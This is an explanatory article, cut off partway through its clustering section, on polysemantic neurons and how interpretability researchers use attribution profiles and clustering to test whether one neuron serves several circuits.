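# Whether single neurons implement several distinct circuits, and how this is detected

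## What does it mean for one neuron to take part in several circuits?

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of small, nearly identical steps. Each step is a *neuron*: a unit that takes numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

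h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result h is the neuron's *activation* for that input, and the sum inside the brackets is its *pre-activation*. Many networks use the ReLU as f. It sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units in earlier layers that feed a neuron are *upstream* of it, and units in later layers that receive its activation are *downstream*. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies one set of weights across the whole picture. In such a network, "neuron" means a channel, which is all the copies that share those weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed.

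Nobody decides in advance what a neuron in the middle of such a network will respond to. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have to find out afterwards, and the simplest way is to collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. For some neurons, these inputs all show the same thing, such as a dog's head. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, whose top images show both lipstick and wild boars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if, like this one, it responds strongly to two or more unrelated kinds of input. One explanation is that the neuron belongs to several *circuits*, which are subsets of the network's units and connections that each carry out one identifiable computation. Lipstick and boars would then activate the neuron through separate routes that meet only there.

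The word "circuit" has a looser and a stricter use. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set off much of this research, defined a circuit as a subgraph made up of features (properties of the input that the network represents) and the weights that link them. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, describes a later use, in which a circuit is a group of components that closely replicates the full model's performance on a narrow task. The later use is stricter and more informative because it excludes subgraphs that fail to replicate that performance.

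### What researchers saw in 2016 and 2020

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces polysemanticity in machine learning back to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016). Neuroscientists call this property mixed selectivity. Nguyen and his co-authors began with an unsurprising case, the output neuron for "grocery store" in an AlexNet-type classifier, which has to activate for both rows of produce and a shopfront. They called neurons like this *multifaceted*.

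A popular way to see what a neuron detects is activation maximization, which starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. For a multifaceted neuron, this tends to produce a muddle of all the facets. To separate them, the researchers took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and sorted them into ten groups, using the 4,096 activations of the layer just below the output to describe each image. They then ran the optimisation once per group, starting from the average of the 15 images nearest the group's centre. For the grocery store neuron, this gave separate pictures of produce, a cashier and a façade.

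Hidden neurons, the ones between input and output, were stranger. One kept producing something like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. Its top 15 images included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, which suggested that it detected "something underwater". But a wider set of strongly activating images also contained bells, human faces and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues then applied two methods that mark the pixels responsible for an activation. One gave mostly noise. The other picked out the outlines of all these objects, many of them round and vaguely like goggles. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the neuron was an amalgam of separate concepts, a detector of one odd shape, or part of a code spread over many neurons.

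Four years later, Olah's group reported a clearer case. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, another image classifier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argued that the neuron isn't detecting a hidden property common to all three, because the images optimised to activate it contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Olah's group also followed a car signal through the weights. One of the middle layers has a clean car detector, excited by windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no equivalent, and the car signal instead goes to a number of neurons that mostly seem to serve as dog detectors. This is better evidence than a gallery of top images because the connections show a pure car neuron's output being mixed with something else. How later layers separate cars from dogs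 again is less well documented. The group said they believe the arrangement is useful because a later layer can recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Estimates of how common such neurons are depend on the range of activations examined. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) inspected 128 neurons of an image classifier by hand, looking at their highest activations. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examines a wider range of activations and estimates that about 85% of neurons are polysemantic. Many neurons seem to respond to related concepts at their highest activations but to unrelated ones at lower activations.

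### One set of weights for every input

A polysemantic neuron that responds to both cats and cars has no separate part for each. It applies the same incoming weights to every input and sends its activation through the same outgoing weights to the same downstream units. Taking part in several circuits can therefore only mean that different inputs drive the neuron through different upstream units, that its output serves different purposes downstream, or both.

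A toy neuron makes this concrete. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1).

Suppose the network meets two kinds of input. Kind A switches on x₁ and x₂; kind B switches on x₃ and x₄.

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kind B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
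| x₁ only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds give activation 1, so no record of this neuron's activations can separate A from B, and neither can a downstream unit that receives only h. A and B differ in which upstream units supplied the sum. The methods in this field therefore compute an *attribution profile* for each sample, a list of how much each upstream unit contributed to the neuron's activation.

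In the third row of the table, turning on x₁ and x₃, a combination that belongs to neither kind, also gives 1. The four weights are equal, so they give no reason to group x₁ with x₂. The two count as a group only because the inputs this network receives turn them on together. With different data, the grouping may change even if every weight stays the same. A claim that two pathways run into this neuron is therefore about both the network and a particular set of data. Real neurons have unequal weights, and for some of them the weights alone will reveal more about the grouping, but it always depends to some extent on the data.

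### Four situations that can look alike

The images that most strongly activate a neuron may fall into two groups that seem unrelated. This could have at least four different causes, and only one of them is what people usually mean by several circuits in one neuron.

The piles may share a feature that the researcher has missed. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes a multimodal neuron that might fire for both a photograph and a drawing of a famous person. The two images have little in common pixel by pixel, but they show the same person. The goggle-shaped outline that Nguyen's group suspected would be a simpler shared feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that a concept need not have a natural human description, so calling inputs "unrelated" often means only that people see no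 relation between them.

In language models, inputs that seem to express several concepts may simply contain the same word, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out. A neuron that fires on "bank" in a text about rivers and again in a text about loans may be responding to the word's spelling.

In the toy example, earlier layers have already combined photographs and drawings, so both activate the same pair of inputs, x₁ and x₂, and there is only one pathway. If photographs and drawings instead activate separate upstream units and are first combined at this neuron, its inputs arrive by two pathways.

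A neuron like that is an "A or B" detector. The best-described example is in *Zoom In*. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to both. The network could have simply added up eyes, fur and snout regardless of their position, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found the more elaborate scheme. They add that some more direct connections bypass the left and right pathways. Both routes into the final neuron are visible in the weights, but its output means "dog head" whichever way the dog is facing, and downstream units use it in only one way.

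Whether the dog-head neuron belongs to two circuits or to one circuit with two branches is partly a question of terminology, which Olah's group settled by calling the neuron multifaceted and reserving "polysemantic" for the special case in which the facets are unrelated. A method that uses only upstream contributions would find two groups of them for both the dog-head neuron and the cat-and-car neuron, and those groups would not show that the first neuron has one function and the second has two.

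For a neuron to have two jobs, its output must end up doing different things on different inputs, even though the outgoing weights never change. Other units have to supply the difference. Let the toy neuron feed two downstream units:

P = ReLU(h + u − 1) and Q = ReLU(h + v − 1),

where u is 1 only on inputs of kind A and v is 1 only on inputs of kind B. On an A input, h is 1 and u is 1, so P is 1 and Q is 0. On a B input it is the other way round. Set h to zero and both P and Q stay silent on everything, so both need the neuron. The same activation of 1 helps to produce P in one context and Q in another. This is the situation of separate input pathways with separate uses, and it deserves the name of several circuits in one neuron if anything does.

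Training can produce neurons that take part in several circuits, at least in small networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to output the absolute value of each input. Without sharing neurons, this takes two neurons per input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When most inputs were usually zero, the trained networks used the same neurons for several inputs. In one recurring pattern, a neuron receives one input with a weight such as 2 and another with a weight such as −½, then passes its activation to the first input's output with weight ½ and to the second's with weight 2.

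If the first input is 1, the activation is 2, and the first output correctly receives 1. If the second input is −1, the activation is ½, and the second output correctly receives 1. The neuron therefore takes part in two computations, each with its own input and output. But each computation also adds an error to the other's output. The second output receives a spurious 4 in the first case, and the first output receives a spurious ¼ in the second. The error of 4 would make the second output badly wrong, so another neuron strongly inhibits that output in exactly that case, and a final ReLU then sets it to zero. An analysis of the shared neuron alone would miss how the inhibiting neuron keeps the two computations separate.

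The inputs may also form a continuous range instead of two piles. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 each prefer one orientation. As a curve rotates away from that orientation, the detector's activation fades gradually and the detector for the neighbouring orientation takes over. The upstream units of a curve detector are mostly simpler curve detectors with similar orientations, so a small rotation should shift their contributions only slightly, with no point at which one pathway stops and another begins. The toy neuron can show the same pattern if its inputs may take values between 0 and 1. If x₁ and x₂ equal 1 − t, and x₃ and x₄ equal t, the inputs always add up to 2 and the activation is always 1, while the input changes gradually from a pure A at t = 0 to a pure B at t = 1. A researcher whose samples came mostly from near the two ends would see two kinds of input and might well conclude that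 there are two circuits.

In the 2016 visualizations by Nguyen and colleagues, the facets of neurons in the lower-middle layers differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour. These differences sound much more like positions on a scale than separate things. The procedure still returned ten facets for every neuron, because the researchers had set that number in advance. They listed the true number of facets as an open question.

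### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is called polysemantic when it is observed to respond to things that seem unrelated. Many people use *polysemanticity* interchangeably with *superposition*, but superposition is a hypothesis about a whole layer. Under this hypothesis, the layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, with these directions almost, but not exactly, at right angles.

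This is possible because a space of n dimensions has exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, although only n can be exactly perpendicular. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at any moment, the interference stays small, and a nonlinear function can filter much of it out. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but began to store the others too, in directions that were not all perpendicular, when the features were rarely active.

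If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, so superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity. Superposition can also occur without neurons. A word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word, can hold more features than it has coordinates. No single coordinate means anything in particular, because the architecture does not single any of them out. Applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately does single them out, creating what researchers call a *privileged basis*. It makes sense to ask what an individual neuron responds to only when there is a privileged basis. Even then, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), the nonlinearity only makes meaning more likely to concentrate in single neurons, and some neurons remain polysemantic.

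Polysemanticity can also occur in networks with at least as many neurons as features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and others on such networks. Random initial weights can place two features close to the same neuron, and training may then leave them there even though other neurons are free. The review concludes that polysemantic responses alone do not show what caused the mixing.

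A neater example comes from the online essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. It concerns a network with four hidden neurons that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. Since

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²],

a natural solution is to have some neurons approximate the square of x + y and others the square of x − y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find a neuron that fires when x is large and also when y is large, and would probably write it down as polysemantic. Yet there are two features and four neurons, and nothing is in superposition. The essay's author still thinks that superposition causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, and admits to having no concrete demonstration of the alternative there.

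Neither superposition nor polysemanticity establishes that a neuron takes part in separate circuits. Superposition concerns how many features a layer represents and the angles between them. A layer can store many features and pass them on without computing anything separate for each, and Elhage et al. treated computation in superposition as a further result that needed its own experiment. Polysemanticity is even weaker evidence about mechanism, because a neuron can be labelled polysemantic when researchers miss a feature that its inputs share, or can become polysemantic because of its random initial weights.

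Methods that look for circuits inside neurons assume that distinct concepts reach a neuron through distinct circuits. Dreyer and colleagues hypothesize that polysemanticity arises because multiple circuits share one node, with a unique subgraph for each pure feature. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) build on the same idea in *DUNE*, a newer method. They reason that if inputs showing distinct concepts activate the same unit, the network should have used different upstream circuits, though in practice they examine only the part of each circuit that lies one layer back. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for a search, and interventions on the network can test what the search finds, but it depends on someone's judgement of which concepts are distinct. In the multiplication network, "x is large" and "y is large" look like distinct concepts and arrive through different inputs, so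 the assumption would give two circuits for what is one half of a single product.

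## How is a neuron's activation traced to its inputs, one sample at a time?

The toy neuron in the previous section adds up four inputs, subtracts 1, and gives the same activation to inputs of kind A and kind B. To tell the two kinds apart, a researcher can look at the calculation just before the addition and keep the separate terms. If the upstream units have activations a₁ to aₙ and the neuron has weights w₁ to wₙ, the terms are

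cᵢ = wᵢaᵢ.

The list c = (c₁, …, cₙ) is the neuron's attribution profile on that sample. The toy neuron's weights are all 1, so its profile is (1, 1, 0, 0) on an A input and (0, 0, 1, 1) on a B input.

Researchers often compare two profiles by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the profiles point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The profiles for A and B have a similarity of 0. The odd input that turned on x₁ and x₃ has the profile (1, 0, 1, 0), which has a similarity of ½ to both A's and B's.

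Bağcı and colleagues compute these products for image models. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, does the same for the language model GPT-2 small and calls the result a neuron embedding. The products and the bias add up exactly to the pre-activation. The bias belongs to no upstream unit, so the profile omits it. The toy neuron's profile on an A input therefore sums to 2, although the pre-activation is 1. Omitting the bias cannot create a difference between two samples, because it is the same for every sample.

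Comparing the upstream activations themselves would also pick up differences that don't affect the neuron. Suppose the toy neuron had a fifth input, with weight 0, that is on for bright pictures and off for dark ones. The raw activations would then differ between bright and dark pictures of the same kind, while the fifth entry of the profile would always be 0.

### Gradients, relevance and baselines

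Multiplying weights by activations works when the upstream units feed the neuron directly. A more general formula uses the gradient, which measures how fast the neuron's activation h changes as an upstream activation changes:

cᵢ = aᵢ · ∂h/∂aᵢ.

This is *gradient times activation*, which Dreyer and colleagues use for the layer directly below a neuron. If the neuron is an active ReLU, the derivative is wᵢ and the result is the same as before. If the ReLU is off, the derivative is 0, and so is every entry in the profile. A smooth nonlinear function f multiplies every entry by the same factor, f′ at the current pre-activation. This changes the profile's length but not its direction, unless f′ is negative, which reverses it.

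*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts from the neuron's activation and divides it among the upstream units in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = h · cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₙ), with cᵢ = wᵢaᵢ.

It then divides each unit's share among the units below it in the same way. A unit that feeds several units above it adds up the shares it receives from them. The aim is to conserve the total from layer to layer. On an A input, the toy neuron's activation of 1 comes from two equal contributions, so the shares are (½, ½, 0, 0).

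A common variant, ε-LRP, adds the bias to the denominator, along with a tiny number ε to prevent division by zero. The toy neuron's denominator is then 2 − 1 = 1, and the profile is (1, 1, 0, 0) again. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that this variant equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) reaches the same result, and identifies gradient times input as the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around an all-zero input.

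*Integrated gradients* replaces the gradient at one point with its average along a straight line from a baseline a′ to the actual activations a:

cᵢ = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂aᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at a′ + α(a − a′).

The entries always sum to the difference between the neuron's activation on the sample and on the baseline, a property called completeness. For the toy neuron with an all-zero baseline, the ReLU is off for the first half of the line and on for the second half, so the average gradient is ½.

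| Method | Profile on an A input | Sum of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times activation | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| LRP, bias left out | (½, ½, 0, 0) | 1 |
| LRP, bias included | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (½, ½, 0, 0) | 1 |

All five profiles point in the same direction. B inputs give the mirror image, so the similarity between A and B is 0 for every method. With one layer of weights, one nonlinear function and a zero baseline, these methods only multiply the terms wᵢaᵢ by a common factor. Researchers tracing an activation back one layer can therefore use the method that needs the least compute.

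The choice of baseline matters more. Suppose the baseline is the average of an A input and a B input, (½, ½, ½, ½). The toy neuron's activation is 1 there too and stays at 1 along the whole line from the baseline to either input. Integrated gradients now gives (½, ½, −½, −½) for A and (−½, −½, ½, ½) for B, so their similarity falls from 0 to −1. With a zero baseline, an upstream unit gets credit whenever it is active, but with an average baseline it gets credit only when it is more active than usual and a negative entry when it is less active than usual.

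The choice of baseline matters when some upstream units are always on. Suppose the toy neuron has an extra input that is always 1, with a weight of 3, and its bias is lowered to −4 to compensate. With a baseline of zero, the profiles become (1, 1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 3), and their similarity rises to 9/11, or about 0.82, although A and B still arrive by separate routes. With the average as baseline, the constant input contributes 0. Real networks contain such units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed twelve neurons of Llama 3.1 8B from its analysis by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many places in the text.

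Integrated gradients also has several versions for units inside a network. One varies a single upstream unit from zero to its actual value while holding the others fixed. If computed exactly, the result equals the drop in the neuron's activation when that unit alone is set to zero. On an A input, setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero reduces the toy neuron's activation from 1 to 0. Each input is therefore credited with the full activation of 1, and the credits add up to 2. This version is close to an actual intervention but does not satisfy completeness.

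### Longer paths and gated neurons

The methods can give very different results when many layers separate the upstream unit from whatever it influences. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which in a deep network can poorly predict the effect of a large one.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, measured how well gradients predict the effect of changing a component's activation in a language model. They used 100 pairs of sentences about one person giving something to another, with the two people's names swapped within each pair. For each component, they replaced its activation on one sentence with its activation on the other and recorded how the output changed. For the outputs of the neuron layers in GPT-2 Large, the gradients' predictions had almost no correlation with the actual changes (0.006), while those of their own method, RelP, had a correlation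 of 0.956.

RelP runs the network as usual but simplifies it before computing gradients. It treats the nonlinear parts as constants, fixed at the values they have on the current sample:

- An activation function such as SiLU multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP freezes that number.
- A normalisation layer divides activations by a measure of their overall size. RelP freezes the divisor.
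- An attention layer brings in information from other tokens (words or word fragments), using weights that it computes from the text. RelP freezes those weights.

What remains is linear, apart from any gates. Arora and colleagues point out that integrated gradients and RelP agree on the linear part, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. RelP needs one backward pass through the network, while their version of integrated gradients used ten.

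Because the attention weights are frozen, RelP also assigns no relevance to an upstream neuron whose only role is to determine which earlier words the attention layer uses. Two pathways that differ only in such neurons would have the same profile.

Gates need a separate rule. In many recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the same upstream activations,

g = p₁a₁ + … + pₙaₙ and u = q₁a₁ + … + qₙaₙ,

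and its activation is h = SiLU(g) · u. After RelP has frozen the SiLU's multiplier at a constant s, this is h = s·g·u. Gradient times activation then gives unit i the credit

s(pᵢaᵢu + qᵢaᵢg),

and these credits sum to 2h, because the calculation credits the whole product once through g and again through u. The *half rule* divides them by 2. If s = 1, g = 2a₁ and u = 3a₂, and both upstream activations are 1, then the neuron's activation is 6. The plain gradient gives (6, 6) and the half rule gives (3, 3). Without the correction, attribution would double every time a path passed through a gated layer.

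Multiplication had caused problems for attribution methods before. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* found that DeepLIFT, which approximates integrated gradients in a single step, failed to produce meaningful results on recurrent networks that multiply the outputs of units together.

Under the half rule, the effective weight of upstream unit i in a gated neuron is ½s(pᵢu + qᵢg), which depends on the sample. The same upstream activation can therefore push h up on one sample and down on another, even though the stored weights never change. The simple neuron of the previous section cannot combine pathways in this way, because its profiles differ only because the upstream activations differ.

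An early neuron can affect one several layers later either directly or through neurons in between. Arora and colleagues compute the direct effect by blocking the gradient through the intermediate neuron layers, and the total effect by letting it pass. In a profile of total effects, the same influence is counted for both the early neuron and the intermediate neurons that pass it on, so direct effects are easier to interpret when tracing separate pathways.

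### Profiles of downstream effect

To find out whether a neuron's output has separate uses, a researcher also needs a profile of its downstream effects. The upstream method doesn't work here, because the outgoing weights are fixed and multiplying them by the neuron's activation gives the same list of numbers for every sample, up to scale. The toy neuron feeds P and Q with weights of 1, so A and B would both get (1, 1).

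The gradient solves this by accounting for the other inputs to the downstream units. The entry for P is h · ∂P/∂h. On an A input, P is active and passes on changes in h, while Q has a pre-activation of exactly 0, where the ReLU's derivative is conventionally 0. The downstream profile is therefore (1, 0) on A and (0, 1) on B, and the similarity between the two is 0. The dog-head neuron from the previous section should instead have two groups of upstream profiles, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, but only one group of downstream profiles.

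In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute both kinds of profile for language models, using gradients simplified by RelP. For a given neuron and prompt, one vector lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other lists how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. They trace back to the input because nearby text often explains little of a neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for neuron activations only in the first three layers.

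*ADAG* uses these profiles to group different neurons that behave alike on the same prompts. Comparing one neuron across different prompts is harder because the third entry in one input profile may be for "Dallas" and the third in another for "the", which makes any similarity between the two profiles meaningless. Finding several circuits in one neuron requires entries that refer to the same things on every sample, such as upstream or downstream neurons.

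### Positions in an image and the length of a profile

Each channel in a convolutional network has an activation at every position in the image, so a profile with one entry per upstream channel has to combine positions. One option is to trace only the position where the neuron is most active. If the neuron's filter covers a three-by-three block, each upstream channel still contributes nine terms. Adding them up loses their spatial arrangement, so a channel that contributes +3 at the top of the block and −3 at the bottom gets an entry of 0, the same as a channel that was never active.

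Another option is to average the neuron's activation over the whole image and trace the average. A photograph with a lipstick in one corner and a boar in another would then have a profile between the lipstick and boar profiles, which might look like evidence for a continuum.

Dreyer and colleagues rank images by the neuron's highest activation at any position, but their formula does not specify how to combine the upstream positions. Bağcı and colleagues avoid this problem by treating every position in an image as a separate sample and limiting their method to layers in which a unit takes input from only one position at a time. Foote likewise traces the single text token on which the neuron activates strongly.

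Profiles also differ in length, since strong inputs produce larger contributions than weak ones. Suppose the toy neuron has the profile (3, 3, 0, 0) on a strong A input, (1, 1, 0, 0) on a weak A input and (0, 0, 1, 1) on a weak B input. The ordinary distance between the two A profiles is about 2.8, while the weak A and weak B profiles are only 2 apart. A method using these distances could group the two weak inputs together and leave the strong one by itself. Bağcı and colleagues therefore rescale every profile to length 1, so the comparison depends on which upstream units contributed and not on how strongly. Cosine similarity, which Foote uses, has the same effect. The drawback is that a sample that barely activates the neuron counts as much as one that activates it strongly.

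### The choice of samples

A pathway can only show up if some of the samples use it. Dreyer and colleagues take the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly. Suppose A inputs drive the toy neuron to an activation of 3 and B inputs drive it only to 1. If the dataset contains a few hundred A inputs, all 100 images will be A inputs, and the neuron will seem to have only one pathway.

Foote tried to reduce this risk by capturing more varied behaviour. He searched 10,000 texts for examples that reached at least 75% of the neuron's highest known activation, and kept the first 100 he found instead of the 100 with the highest activations. For one neuron in GPT-2 small, examples of the common behaviour outnumbered examples of a rare one by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a random set of 100 contains about two rare examples on average, and roughly one set in seven contains none. The 75% cut-off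 would also still exclude every B input in the example above, because an activation of 1 is only a third of the maximum.

Sampling from the whole range of activations would include weaker behaviours, and the previous section described evidence that unrelated concepts often appear only at lower activations. But profiles are less reliable at low activations. When positive and negative contributions almost cancel, many small terms can affect the profile's direction, and rescaling it to length 1 hides how little the neuron responded. Below the ReLU's threshold, gradient times activation gives no profile. One could sample separately from several bands of activation, which would at least show whether a pathway appears only in weak responses. Gated neurons can also have strongly negative activations, which a search for the highest values misses. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues collected the strongest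 examples of both signs.

Repeated material can cause the opposite error. If every position in an image counts as a sample, the top set may include several neighbouring positions from the same photograph. Their profiles will be nearly identical and can form a tight group that reflects a single picture. In their main experiments, Bağcı and colleagues kept only two random positions per image to save memory, which also limits this duplication.

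### The same neuron in rotated coordinates

Every profile so far rests on the assumption that the upstream units are the right things to list. For example, a neuron might have weights (1, 1) and receive upstream activations (1, 0) on one sample and (0, 1) on another. The same upstream space can be described with axes turned by 45 degrees, with the weights and activations converted to match.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
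|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) |
| Upstream activations, sample 1 | (1, 0) | (1/√2, −1/√2) |
| Upstream activations, sample 2 | (0, 1) | (1/√2, 1/√2) |
| Weighted sum on either sample | 1 | 1 |
| Profile, sample 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Profile, sample 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine similarity of the profiles | 0 | 1 |

The neuron computes the same thing in both columns, but it seems to have two separate pathways on the original axes and one on the rotated axes. Any neuron can be made to show a single pathway by rotating the upstream space until the neuron's weights lie along the first axis. All its profiles then have a single non-zero entry, and any two samples with positive weighted sums have a similarity of 1. Profiles can therefore be evidence of separate pathways only if there is a reason to prefer one set of axes to another.

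*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) considers a network of two linear layers, f(x) = xW₁W₂. Inserting a rotation O and its inverse between the layers changes nothing, since xW₁OO⁻¹W₂ is the same function. With a ReLU between the layers, the rotation no longer cancels. The ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the table's rotated coordinates, the same vector is (0, −√2), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), losing the information. An element-wise nonlinear function such as ReLU therefore makes the individual units part of how the network works.

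Even with a ReLU, one can double an upstream neuron's activation and halve the weight applied to it without changing the network's function. This doesn't affect the profiles, because the product wᵢaᵢ stays the same. Reordering the neurons also preserves the function, and only reorders the profiles' entries.

Such a rotation is easy to cancel in one part of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each token has a *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that every layer reads through linear weights and adds its output to. No element-wise nonlinear function acts on the stream. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that if Q rotates the stream h, and its inverse Qᵀ rotates the weights W that read it, then (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. The only obstacle is the normalisation between the stream and the weights.

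This obstacle largely disappears for RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. So, as *ARO* (2026) describes, the entire transformer computes the same function after a rotation, provided that every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream gets the same rotation.

In practice, the choice of coordinates isn't quite free. Normalisation layers often multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. Trained models also develop preferred coordinates in the residual stream, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes to Adam, the usual training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of axes. But these effects are a much weaker reason to use those coordinates than a nonlinear function acting on each one would be.

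Foote's profiles depend on the choice of axes for the residual stream, because they multiply a neuron's weights by the vector that the neuron reads from the stream. The neuron itself sits behind a nonlinear function, and its activation is well defined whatever the axes. But the entries in its profile are residual-stream coordinates, so another choice of axes could move two profiles closer together or further apart. A researcher could check how much this matters by rotating the stream and the weights at random and recomputing the similarities.

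A better solution is to list the neurons that wrote to the stream instead of its coordinates. An upstream neuron j with activation aⱼ adds aⱼvⱼ to the stream, where vⱼ is the list of its outgoing weights. With the normalisation frozen, its direct contribution to a neuron that reads the stream with weights w is proportional to

aⱼ(w · vⱼ).

A rotation changes w and vⱼ but not their dot product. If one upstream neuron writes (1, 0) in the example above and another writes (0, 1), the profiles over these two neurons are (1, 0) and (0, 1) both before and after the rotation. Arora and colleagues use this approach for their neuron-to-neuron attributions. They suspect that the privileged basis is also why circuits made of neuron activations need fewer units than circuits made of the layer's outputs.

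### Is polysemanticity only a choice of basis?

The rotation example suggests a broader objection. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes polysemanticity as a consequence of how easily one can change the basis of a vector space. Its example is a network that represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1), so that each concept has its own coordinate. An equivalent network could represent them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) and produce the same outputs. Each coordinate in the second network responds to all three concepts, but the computation is no more mixed than in the first. If polysemanticity is only an effect of the choice of basis, then looking for circuits inside a polysemantic neuron is a mistake, because the neuron is just one axis of an inconvenient basis.

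The objection holds for a linear system, and the paper states that there must be no nonlinearities such as activation functions. But the neurons it cites as typical, including the one that responds to lipstick and boars, are those that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet-50. Like a transformer, ResNet-50 keeps a running sum that its layers add to, but it applies a ReLU after every addition. Rotating that neuron away would therefore change the network, as would rotating away the upstream units in its profile. So whether lipstick and boars arrive through different units depends on the network and the data, not on a choice of axes.

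The objection is much stronger for a coordinate of a transformer's residual stream. If coordinate 300 responds to two unrelated topics, that may show little more than how the axes happen to be oriented.

The argument from privileged bases is also limited, because activation functions don't force a network to give each concept its own neuron. A concept may well be spread over several upstream neurons, each of which also represents other concepts. The profile then correctly lists which units supplied the activation, but its entries may be as hard to interpret as the neuron the profile was meant to explain.

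## How are attribution profiles clustered, and how is the number of clusters decided?

An attribution profile places each sample at a point in a space with one axis per upstream unit. Samples that drive the neuron through the same units lie in similar directions. A clustering algorithm then groups points that are closer to one another than to the rest. Dreyer and colleagues use k-means, Foote uses agglomerative clustering, and Bağcı and colleagues use HDBSCAN. The user must make different decisions for each algorithm, and not all three can show that a neuron has only one pathway.

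### k-means

The user of k-means chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, often on randomly chosen samples, and then repeats two steps. It assigns every sample to the nearest centre, and it moves each centre to the average of its samples. It stops when no sample changes group. Along the way it reduces the total squared distance between the samples and their centres,

W = Σ |xᵢ − μᵢ|²,

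where μᵢ is the centre of the group that contains sample xᵢ. Different starting centres can lead to different groups, so users usually run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the smallest W. If every profile has length 1, the squared distance between two profiles is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so k-means then groups profiles that point in similar directions.

k-means always returns k groups. It can't leave out a sample that fits nowhere, and it returns a single cluster only if the user sets k to 1. Trying several values of k and comparing W doesn't help much, because the best possible W gets smaller with every added centre and reaches zero when each sample has its own.

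Many researchers choose k with the *silhouette* instead. If a is a sample's average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

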